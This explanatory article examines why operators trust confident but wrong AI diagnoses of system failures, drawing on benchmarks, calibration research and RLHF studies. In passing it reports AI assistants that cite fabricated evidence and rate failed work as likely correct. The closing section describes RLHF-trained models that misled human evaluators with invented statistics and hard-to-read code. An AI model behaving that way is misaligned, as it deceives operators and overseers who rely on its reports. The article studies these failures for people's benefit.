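# Operator trust in confident but wrong AI explanations of system failures

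## What does an AI do when it explains a system failure to an operator?

An AI diagnostic assistant examines the records of a failing technical system and gives the operator a diagnosis, meaning the cause of the failure, and an explanation, meaning the reasons and evidence for that diagnosis. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The operator is the person in charge of the system, who may be an engineer on call for a website, a technician in a refinery control room or a pilot. Amazon and Microsoft both offer such assistants to companies that run software in their data centres. Microsoft also lets its assistant carry out repairs where the customer's rules permit.

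An AI assistant can give a diagnosis that is plausible, confidently worded and wrong. The operator then has to decide whether to act on it, often within minutes and without having read the evidence themselves.

### Faults, symptoms and telemetry

Reliability engineers have standard terms for system problems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", which reflects the fact that people infer faults rather than measure them directly. A symptom is any visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a slow page. The root cause is the fault that started the failure, and root cause analysis (RCA) means tracing the symptoms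 back to it.

Symptoms often appear far from the root cause because components depend on one another. Suppose component B uses a service that component A provides. An error inside A spreads until it makes that service incorrect. To B, this failure of A is an external fault, which causes errors inside B and may make B fail its own users. This can repeat from component to component, so the place where customers notice trouble may be several steps from the original fault and have no defect of its own. Some errors along the way go undetected, which leaves the evidence linking the symptom to the root cause incomplete.

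Large online services consist of many small programs that can call one another in long chains. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing these chains with telemetry, the data a system produces about itself. Telemetry includes logs, which are messages that programs write as they run; metrics, which are measurements over time, such as the share of requests that fail; and traces, which record the path of a single request from one program to the next.

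Some engineers reject the idea of a single root cause. John Allspaw argues in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* that complex systems have none, and that people look for one because a single bug is something they can fix. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that one failure often results from several coexisting faults. The objection is sound for anyone writing the history of an outage. But an operator in the middle of one has a narrower question, which is what condition to remove to stop the failure, and "root cause" still works tolerably well for that.

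### From alert to report

An investigation normally begins with an alert, which monitoring software sends when a measurement looks abnormal. Riddell and colleagues had to generate alerts from raw data for their experiments, so they used a common statistical rule that flags a metric when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean. Such an alert identifies something unusual but not its cause. An alert or a new ticket is enough for Amazon's assistant to start an investigation without a human request, according to its documentation, AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*.

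The language model then needs access to the failing system. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) point out in *ARGUS* that a model without live data cannot tell the current incident from patterns in its training material. Their assistant, ARGUS, diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines. It gets its data through read-only tools. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back as text. Before the first query, ARGUS also adds background to the model's instructions, including written diagnostic procedures and any similar past incidents it finds.

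Tools differ in how much of the analysis they leave to the model. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) describes one design in which the model writes its own analysis programs, and another that gives it six ready-made functions for fetching metrics, summary statistics and service dependencies. Neither design ranks the possible causes. The model chooses where to look and interprets the results, so its diagnosis can be wrong even when the data is accurate.

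The model investigates in a loop. It writes a short piece of reasoning, issues a query, receives the result and reasons again. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) contains a typical instruction for such an agent. The model must first read a map of the system's dependencies and tabulate the alerts. It then proposes hypotheses with a plan for testing each, collects evidence for and against them, and assembles a causal chain. Before concluding, it must make sure the chain explains every alert.

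In principle, human troubleshooters work in much the same way. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, describes a cycle of proposing causes and testing them against observations. AWS says its assistant generates several competing hypotheses and checks each against counter-evidence. This is a vendor's account of a design, and how closely models follow it in practice would have to be measured.

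ARGUS limits the number of queries in this loop, and it rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence required for that type of alert. If a program keeps crashing, for example, the model must have retrieved both the program's state and its logs. The rule cannot check whether that evidence favours the stated cause over another.

The output is short. ARGUS posts a message in the chat channel where the engineers already work. The message gives the root cause near the top, then the causal account, a list of evidence with the source of each item, numbered fixes and a confidence label. Riddell and colleagues instead ask their models for a ranked list of hypotheses, each with a suspected component, a type of fault, the path it spread along and a justification. In a demonstration by AWS, a complete report arrives less than five minutes after an alarm about server errors. The report traces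 the errors to a database that was refusing writes, attributes this to a recent code release, and suggests either more database capacity or a rollback to the previous version of the code. In a similar example that Microsoft gives for its product, the assistant checks logs, metrics and recent releases, finds a memory leak and suggests a rollback.

### A constructed example: the checkout failure

The following case is invented. An online shop has a checkout service that takes customers' orders and saves them in a database. Several other services use the same database, which accepts only a limited number of connections at once. Every request that reads or writes data needs a connection.

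| Time | Event | Cited by the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Engineers release a new version of the checkout service | Yes |
| 02:08 | A scheduled reporting job starts on the shared database | No |
| 02:10 | Checkout requests start failing | Yes |
| 02:10 | Requests to the account service, whose code nobody has changed for weeks, start failing | No |

The assistant reports that the 02:05 release is the root cause because the new version has a fault in the code that saves orders. As evidence, it cites the release record, a graph showing checkout errors starting to climb at 02:10, and log messages showing checkout timing out while saving an order. It recommends a rollback.

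Every fact in the AI's explanation is true, but the diagnosis is wrong. The reporting job kept opening database connections without releasing them, and by 02:10 none were left. Checkout requests timed out waiting for a connection. A rollback will not help while the job holds the connections, because the old version needs them too. Worse, if the job happens to finish during the rollback, the errors will stop and people will conclude that the release was to blame.

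The wrong explanation is plausible. Google's engineers recommend looking at recent changes first, since a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. The five-minute delay also seems natural, because teams often move traffic to a new version gradually. But evidence favors one cause over another only if it is more likely under that cause, and timeouts that begin at 02:10 are about as likely with a bug in the checkout code as with a database that has run out of connections.

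The account service's failure distinguishes the two explanations. The service uses the same database as checkout and had no new release, but it is failing too. A fault in checkout's order-saving code would not affect the account service, but a shortage of database connections would affect both. That is enough to reject the diagnosis as written, though a bad checkout release could in principle have used up the shared connections. A list of the programs holding connections would settle that, and it would show the reporting job.

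Google's chapter describes a real case in which the same sort of check ruled out a suspected cause. An internal application had become nearly ten times slower, and a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with an increase in one type of database call that often points to a missing index. The investigators then found that image requests had slowed down too, although the application did not fetch images from that database, so the correlation was spurious. A security scanner had caused the application to create thousands of access-control records, which it then had to go through on every request.

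### The cause, the evidence and the recommended action

The checkout report has a wrong cause, accurate evidence and a useless recommendation, but other combinations are possible. An assistant could correctly name the reporting job as the cause but cite a log message that does not exist. This would be a failure of grounding, where the cited evidence does not exist or does not support the claim. The assistant could also name the correct cause but recommend restarting the database, which would cut off every service in the shop. Or it could wrongly blame a rush of customers and recommend a higher connection limit, which would allow orders to go through again.

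For this reason a single accuracy figure leaves out a good deal. Senja and colleagues deliberately introduced faults in ten scenarios and had two raters separately score each ARGUS report for the correctness of the cause, the evidence for it and the usefulness of the fixes, with an experienced on-call engineer settling disagreements. They write that ARGUS named the correct root cause all ten times, though by their stricter scoring the cause was fully right in eight and partly right in two. The evidence and the fixes each earned full marks in seven scenarios, but the fixes failed outright in two. In one of those two, ARGUS correctly found that a program could not start because the requested version of its software image did not exist, but then proposed a command that searched a different company's image registry. Ten scenarios at one firm are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they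 show that a correct diagnosis can come with a bad fix.

Sometimes a diagnosis is correct but incomplete. An engineer told Senja and colleagues about an incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system could not fetch an image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, in an Amazon service that ARGUS could not access. Nothing in the report indicated that there was a deeper cause to find. An assistant diagnosing the checkout failure without access to the shop's job scheduler would be in a similar position.

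### What the operator does with the report

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude: a person expects a machine or another person to further their aims in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's output, and it doesn't always match trust. One operator at the shop may think highly of the assistant and still check the account service before acting. Another may doubt the diagnosis but roll back anyway, because a rollback is quick and Google advises operators in a major outage to restore service before looking for the root cause. If we used a survey of their trust to predict which of them would act on the diagnosis without checking it, we would pick the wrong one.

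Overreliance is acting on the assistant's output when it is wrong, such as by rolling back the checkout release. The opposite mistake is ignoring correct advice. Suppose that a week later a release does break checkout and the assistant says so, but the operator remembers the reporting job and spends forty minutes searching for another one. Lee and See call the two patterns misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. A warning label that makes operators reject more diagnoses of every kind reduces misuse but increases disuse, so a fair test of any remedy has to count both.

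Automation bias is one route to overreliance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The shop's operator would probably have looked through the graphs of neighbouring services if there had been no assistant, but opens the rollback page after seeing a finished diagnosis on the screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, links this kind of complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do during an outage at two in the morning.

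In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with automated aids, Skitka calls the resulting mistake a commission error, in which a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. At the shop, one operator might roll back the release without ever looking at the account service. Another might see that the service is failing, decide that this must be a separate problem and roll back the release anyway. Putting the account service's graph on the screen would help the first operator but might not help the second.

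A stated confidence level could help the operator decide how much to check a diagnosis, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches actual accuracy. For example, 70% of the diagnoses an assistant gives at 70% confidence should be right. (Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do.) If the assistant had given the release diagnosis at 90% confidence, the error alone would not prove bad calibration, since one in ten such diagnoses should be wrong. If only 60 of 100 diagnoses given at 90% confidence were right, that would prove bad calibration.

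Senja and colleagues found their model's own confidence scores uncalibrated and inconsistent from run to run, so they replaced them with a fixed rule. ARGUS divides the number of successful queries by the number attempted. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds of background material were found, the confidence label is "Very High". A report on a high error rate got this label after all 20 of its queries succeeded, but it received the lowest marks of the ten reports. The checkout diagnosis could get the same label, because the queries for the release record, the error graph and the logs would all have succeeded, and the rule doesn't count the query about the account service that the assistant never made.

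## How often are AI diagnoses of failures wrong, and in what ways?

Published error rates range from zero to more than 95%. Senja and colleagues' assistant named the right cause in all ten of its trials, on faults that its developers had deliberately introduced. The best of the six models that Riddell and colleagues tested put the right cause first in fewer than 4% of cases on their harder dataset. Stronger models were tested in 2026, and the best of them got between a tenth and about two thirds of their diagnoses wrong in some respect, depending on the benchmark.

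### 48,000 simulated investigations

Riddell and colleagues chose open models, which a company can run on its own computers instead of sending telemetry to an outside provider. The models have 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment is still useful because the researchers examined the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

Each run began with the alerts from a single fault and a description of how the system's components depend on one another. The model had to return three ranked hypotheses, and a hypothesis counted as right only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The researchers tried three workflows. In the simplest, the model received everything at once and answered in one pass. In the second, it alternated between reasoning and queries, as ARGUS does. In the third, it wrote a plan, carried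 it out step by step and revised it as results came in.

The faults came from two applications, each made up of many small services. The first dataset has 152 faults of five types. The second has 148 faults of fifteen types, each affecting a whole machine, a service or one running copy of a service.

| | Easier dataset | Harder dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, right cause ranked first | 31% | 3.5% |
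| Best model, right cause among top three | 36% | 8.8% |
| Random guessing, right cause among top three | 6% | 0.4% |

An operator dealing with an outage will usually act on the first hypothesis, so the top row is closest to what they would experience.

The harder dataset is difficult partly because it has more possible answers. On the easier one, a random guess has a one in ten chance of naming the right component and a one in five chance of naming the right fault type, or one in fifty for both. On the harder one, the chances are about one in fifty for the component and one in fifteen for the type. The best model beat chance by more on the harder dataset (22 times the guessing rate, against six times on the easier one), but it still found the actual cause less often. The models were especially poor at identifying the fault type. On the harder dataset, the best of them included the right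 type among its three hypotheses 25% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Letting the models investigate did little to help them identify the cause, and it made the smallest ones much worse. On the easier dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model's three hypotheses included the right component in 31% of cases when it answered in one pass, but in only 5% when it had to plan first. Most of its planned investigations failed before they finished.

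Investigation did improve one part of the answer for some models: the path along which the fault supposedly spread. The researchers checked only whether every link in that path exists in the system, not whether the fault had travelled that way. On the harder dataset, Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, gave at least one valid path in 73% of cases when it worked in the query loop, but the right cause in only 1.7%. The model could usually trace a route through real components and connections while starting from the wrong place. An operator who knows the system well would find nothing odd about such a route.

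### Errors in the evidence and errors in the search

Riddell and colleagues read 170 answers and identified sixteen kinds of reasoning failure. They then used GPT-5, which was not one of the models being tested, to label 3,073 transcripts with these failures. The average transcript contained about five different kinds.

An operator could catch some of these errors by opening the cited evidence. In the researchers' example of fabricated evidence, a model cites an alert about rising disk activity on a database service at 12:05, but no such alert exists. In a related failure, a model writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes that the log would show a refused connection, and then treats that assumption as an observation.

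Another common mistake is to blame the component that reported the problem. For example, a web service logs an error in a downstream service (one it depends on), and the model names the web service as the root cause. Checking that the log message exists would not catch this mistake, because the message is real. The operator has to read it to see that the error occurred in the downstream service.

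Models also get the order of events wrong. In one example, a database starts saving its contents to disk at 12:20, and the model's diagnosis gives this as the cause of memory and disk anomalies that began at 12:15. The timestamps are enough to rule that out if the report includes both.

Anchoring is harder to spot because everything in the report may be true. The model settles on one hypothesis early, such as high memory usage, and never considers a network or disk fault even though alerts point to one. The checkout diagnosis has this defect, since the assistant never looked at the account service.

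A model can also run the right check and fail to use the result. In one case the researchers describe, the model proposes that Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for fast access, is discarding entries. A later query shows Redis behaving normally, but the final answer still gives Redis as the cause. An operator reading a short summary would probably never open the transcript of the investigation, which contains the contradicting result.

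On average, the most common failures were in individual hypotheses: invented evidence, evidence too weak for the claim, events in the wrong order, and unsupported causal links. Arithmetic mistakes were rare. Mistakes from not understanding the domain, such as blaming the observer or reading a fall in memory use as a memory leak, were about equally common across models and workflows. The researchers suggest that models need explicit guidance on how to interpret alerts, and that more planning will not provide it.

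To measure how well each failure predicts a wrong answer, the researchers compared accuracy in transcripts with and without it. Four failures stood out: anchoring, going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence had contradicted. When any one of them was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. These are associations. A difficult incident could easily cause both the circling and the wrong answer, so preventing the circling might not raise accuracy by as much. All four failures concern how the model searched, and a report that lists a cause, some evidence and a fix gives the operator little information about that.

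Blaming the observer was associated with slightly better results. This is an artefact of requiring the models to give three hypotheses even when they had only one good one, so a correct first hypothesis often came with a poor second or third.

### How current models score

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Fault Localization* (August 2026) compares ten combinations of model and agent software on RCABench, a benchmark of failures in systems made up of many small services. The best combination used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and named the right cause first in 90.0% of cases. The same agent software with a Qwen model reached 79.2%. None of the top agents were designed for root cause analysis, and every agent that was did worse.

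Scores are lower on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests models on 59 incidents in Kubernetes clusters. Each incident has a saved snapshot of alerts, logs, metrics, traces and configuration. The model searches the snapshot and submits a list of the components responsible. In one incident, customers cannot reach the front end of a shop, and the correct answer is a network rule that blocks its ports.

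A model that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the causes it listed that are correct. For example, if an incident has one true cause and the model also lists a component that wasn't at fault, it scores 50%. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, used the fewest steps per incident but was not among the top three.

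Only a perfect list of causes earns full marks, so the leading model's average score of 56.2% means that at most 56.2% of its lists were perfect. In at least 43.8% of its attempts, the model either missed a cause or named something that wasn't a cause. Some of those lists would still be useful, because an operator with the true cause and one false lead can check both.

Longer investigations did not give better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took 31 steps on average and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 steps and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models which kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their list of causes, which would mislead a real operator. They also tended to add the testing software that had introduced the fault, an error peculiar to the test.

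OpenRCA, an older benchmark, requires models to find the cause of a failure in tens of gigabytes of raw telemetry. The only result on LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* is 34.9%, from Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer Claude models have since surpassed in general ability. *DataTrace* (2026), from November, still describes strong models as solving well under half of its cases. Better models also seem to make the same kinds of mistakes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers ran five models on the whole benchmark and sorted their errors into twelve types. The most common types appeared in both weak and strong models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

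### Why the scores differ so much

AI diagnoses are wrong partly because a failure's cause can be far removed from its symptoms. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, the agent supplied with OpenRCA was right in 58.6% of cases with the shortest causal chains and 19.0% of those with the longest. Each extra link adds a component that shows symptoms and is therefore easy to blame. The agent paired with Claude Sonnet largely avoided this decline, which suggests that stronger models can handle long chains.

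A diagnosis can also be wrong because the necessary data was never collected, which a better model cannot fix. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) built an assistant around a small model that runs on a single workstation and tested it on a live Kubernetes cluster. In one of their test faults, the system kills a program for using too much memory. An early version of the assistant did not always collect the field that records why a program stopped. When the field was missing, the model answered "CrashLoopBackOff", the Kubernetes label for a program that keeps crashing and restarting, with a confidence of 0.8. That label describes the symptom rather than the cause. The error went away once the developers collected the field, and they report that this improved accuracy more than any change of model or search method during development.

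In the same experiment, Patel and colleagues added a network rule that stopped a group of programs from sending any traffic, so the programs could no longer look up network addresses. The rule applied to the group, not to any single program, so data on one program could miss it. The assistant found the cause in two of five trials when it collected data on one program only, in three of five with data on the whole group, and in all five with data on the whole cluster.

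An assistant with no telemetry does even worse. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that revealed the cause. The models saw only a title and a short summary. The researchers hand-graded 375 diagnoses from GPT-4.1 and two open models, all now old. They judged 99 correct (26.4%), but only seven of those precisely matched the engineers' account.

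A short summary often lacks the information needed to identify the cause, in which case a model should decline to give one. The models declined in only 16 of the 375 cases. Of the other wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts, 73 contained faulty reasoning, and 103 fit none of the researchers' categories.

One of the wrong answers concerned an incident in which Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The model's diagnosis was that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with a "backend service, API, or database". This mostly restates the symptom, and the suggested cause is broad enough to cover most web application failures. The actual cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The answer still scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the correct text because the two shared so many words.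 Tran and colleagues note that earlier research on incident diagnosis relied widely on such measures, which is a reason to be sceptical of high scores in that work.

More data can make a diagnosis worse, though. When Riddell and colleagues withheld traces, the models' diagnoses often improved. With traces, the models had relied mainly on which service called which and made little use of other connections, such as which machine a service was running on. Metrics and logs were more useful. Without metrics, the models typically became 7 to 15 points worse at finding the faulty component, and without logs they became worse at identifying the type of fault.

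Researchers disagree about whether models should explore raw telemetry themselves. *EviRCA* (2026) argues that this is costly and unstable, and that ordinary software should extract the evidence first. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, however, the agents that explored freely did best. The main example in *EviRCA* is the agent supplied with OpenRCA. That agent also did poorly in *Beyond Fault Localization*, with 46.6%, so the problem may be the agent rather than exploration itself.

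The diagnostic method with the best average score across several systems may not be the best one for a particular system. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between methods by their scores on all systems but one, then checked the choice on the system left out. The chosen method was the worse one on up to 5 of 11 systems, and in one case it scored 24.8 percentage points lower than the alternative. A company that buys the assistant with the best published average could therefore get the wrong one for its own software, and would do better to test candidates on its own past incidents.

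### Right cause, wrong explanation

Most of these benchmarks grade only the cause, so they miss correct diagnoses that come with a wrong explanation.

The blocked network rule is the clearest example. When given data from the whole cluster, Patel and colleagues' assistant named this cause correctly in all five analyses but cited the correct evidence in none. Across all 25 analyses of the fault, in every configuration, it never cited the rule. Instead, it cited an error message from the affected application, a scheduling event and a line about the state of a container. The model had been given the rule and could hardly have named the cause without it, but it cited the symptoms as proof.

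An operator who followed those citations would inspect the program that the rule was breaking. A careful operator might even reject the diagnosis, since the cited evidence does not support it. For the other three faults, the citations were right every time. The test was small, with four kinds of fault and one fairly old model, and the researchers changed their automatic grading rules after seeing some of the answers, but zero out of 25 still doesn't look like chance.

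Larger models also have this problem. *DataTrace* reports that OpenRCA 2.0, which grades the causal path as well as the cause, found that a large share of correct identifications lacked proper grounding. *Beyond Fault Localization* similarly found that the agents it tested were much better at identifying the components involved in a failure than the causal links between them.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for diagnosing faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several AI analysts, all running on Claude Sonnet 5, study the same incident separately with different methods, and the system merges and ranks their hypotheses. The researchers tested it on twelve past incidents. In ten of them, one of the top three hypotheses named a file that engineers had changed to fix the fault.

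Two Volvo engineers who knew the fixes then judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the three hypotheses in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. In three incidents, both engineers rejected every explanation because the mechanism was wrong, even though the assistant had pointed to the right file or part of the code. Someone who trusted such an explanation would look in the right place but might well make the wrong change.

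The gap between nine and four is a reason to be cautious about all such figures. Both engineers used the same scale on the same answers, but they gave the same score to only 31% of the hypotheses. If the researchers had asked only one of them, they would have reported a success rate of either 75% or 33%, without knowing that the other engineer's scores gave such a different result.

The Volvo system also ranks a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it separately. This is sensible on the whole, since at least two analysts had contributed to the accepted hypothesis in eight of the nine incidents that had one. But the rule can push down a correct hypothesis that only one analyst reaches. In one incident, a truck on a ramp sometimes drove onto a forbidden edge because it had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its search for ground it could not drive on. The person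 who reported the incident blamed the speed control. Only one analyst found the actual cause, and its hypothesis was ranked third. One of the engineers also accepted the first-ranked hypothesis, although it pointed to none of the code in the fix.

For comparison, Seegers and colleagues gave the same incident to a single AI agent with the same model and tools. All three of its hypotheses followed the reporter's theory about braking and speed control, and all three were wrong. This is also anchoring, but on a person's theory. An operator who shares a hunch with the assistant may get back the same hunch with supporting evidence. Discarding such theories would also be a mistake, since in another incident only the analyst assigned to examine the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both engineers gave full marks.

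Agreement between AI systems is also weaker evidence for some parts of an explanation than for others. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 failed runs of an AI agent that answers questions about company accounts. One AI analyser diagnosed each failure from the agent's transcript. Four other models then read the same transcripts without seeing the analyser's conclusions.

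The analyser and the readers named the same fault in 75 of 80 comparisons, but they placed it within five steps of each other in only 45 and at exactly the same step in 26. The readers had similar difficulty among themselves. In 120 comparisons, they agreed on the fault in 112 and placed it within five steps of each other in 84. The step matters to operators because it determines where they intervene. In a long transcript, two diagnoses of "the agent used the wrong figure" may refer to steps that are far apart.

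Even the high agreement on the fault does not prove the diagnosis correct, since language models can make the same mistake. The analyser and one of the readers both treated one question as faulty because its dates did not match the company's financial year. Galeone and colleagues also believed this until they found that the dates belonged to a firm the company was buying, and that the agent's own search had returned the right document before the agent chose another.

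In another run, the analyser picked out one bad decision and stated that correcting it would fix every calculation that depended on it. In a second run, the same agent happened to make that decision the way the analyser recommended, and it still failed all eight checks. Galeone and colleagues say that a reviewer who had read only the first run would have believed the analyser.

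## Why does a wrong diagnosis sound as certain as a right one?

AI agents tend to express about as much confidence in work that fails as in work that succeeds. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but the average estimate was 73%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%, with an average estimate of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, with an average estimate of 61%. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

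The estimates were too high and barely separated good code from bad, so people could not correct for them just by learning to discount them. Given one success and one failure, GPT's reviewer would rate the success higher 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, compared with 50% by chance.

Wrong diagnoses seem to sound certain partly because finished work looks plausible. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before any code existed, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading code that looked sensible, a reviewer put it at 82%, but the code failed. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed attempts rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%.

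*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers another explanation, that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. That can't fully explain the result here, because the reviewers had not written the code, and they overrated code from other companies' models too.

### Uncertainty that does not reach the text

Language models have some internal signal of their own uncertainty, at least in the cases researchers have been able to examine from the inside. The common claim that models use the same tone for everything because they lack such a signal is therefore wrong for those models.

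One signal is the set of probabilities from which a model picks each word. These are hard to use directly because they depend on phrasing as well as content. A model may give a high probability to the answer being Paris but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, it counted the model's confidence as 70%. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, models that had only learned to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

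Models may learn good calibration because it helps them predict text. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering the 70% would improve its predictions, so training should remove the error. Later training on preferences rewards preferred answers rather than accurate probabilities, and many models that had gone through it were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The version trained on preferences between answers was badly calibrated, while the original and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths, although it made some models underconfident.

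An operator cannot see this kind of confidence in a single diagnosis, because measuring it would take many runs of the same investigation.

Other researchers look for uncertainty in the numbers that a model computes internally to produce each word. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had three small open models answer questions without any mention of confidence. They then fitted a simple formula that uses the internal numbers to predict how often the model gets a given question right. For one Qwen model, the predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. But the confidence that the models stated when asked followed a different pattern in those numbers, almost unrelated to the one for accuracy.

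The mismatch became worse when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Miao and Ungar measured how closely the patterns for confidence and accuracy aligned, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The figure reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, but −0.63 when it also solved the problem. An assistant that writes its diagnosis and confidence label together is likewise combining the two tasks.

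Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested similar formulas on five open models. The formulas nearly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on factual and logic questions, compared with stated confidence, but narrowed it by only about 6 percentage points on maths. Tracing a failure through a system takes many steps, like maths, so the maths result may be the better guide to diagnosis.

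A model's stated confidence does carry some information about its answer, though. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They found that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, before anyone asks how sure it is, and uses that evaluation when it later states its confidence. To test this, they replaced the model's internal numbers just after a high-confidence answer with those from just after a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The evaluation also contained information that the word probabilities did not.

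*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls poor stated confidence a "readout failure": the model has a confidence signal, but it does not reach the text. At least some of that signal does reach the text in the larger Gemma model, whose stated confidence was reasonably close to its accuracy, differing by 12 points on average.

Some models also seem to inflate their confidence when they report it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers that two very small models had rated highly, swapped in the right answers, and looked for the internal components that responded. A small set of components accounted for most of the inflation. Adjusting ten of them cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 points to 2 in the other. This doesn't prove that the adjusted models could tell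 their right answers from their wrong ones, because a model that is right 20% of the time could close the gap completely by giving every answer a confidence of 20%.

These experiments used questions with known answers, and most used small models. An assistant investigating an outage may also be wrong because of data it never collected. In the checkout failure, everything the assistant had retrieved was consistent with a bad release, so its internal signal might well have indicated as much confidence as its text.

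### Training on human approval

Companies train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both. Raters may also give lower ratings to answers that express doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that RLHF preference data is biased against hedged text.

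*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The test used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

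The reading model went through RLHF with two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs that people judged correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
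| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent at least as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. In one answer about academic publishing, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

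The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the passages off so early that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The main model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they had no way to identify a right answer, and training could reward little except persuasion.

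Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could take in that much text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they had rerun the original setup, the reward went up but accuracy fell slightly. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming setup, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

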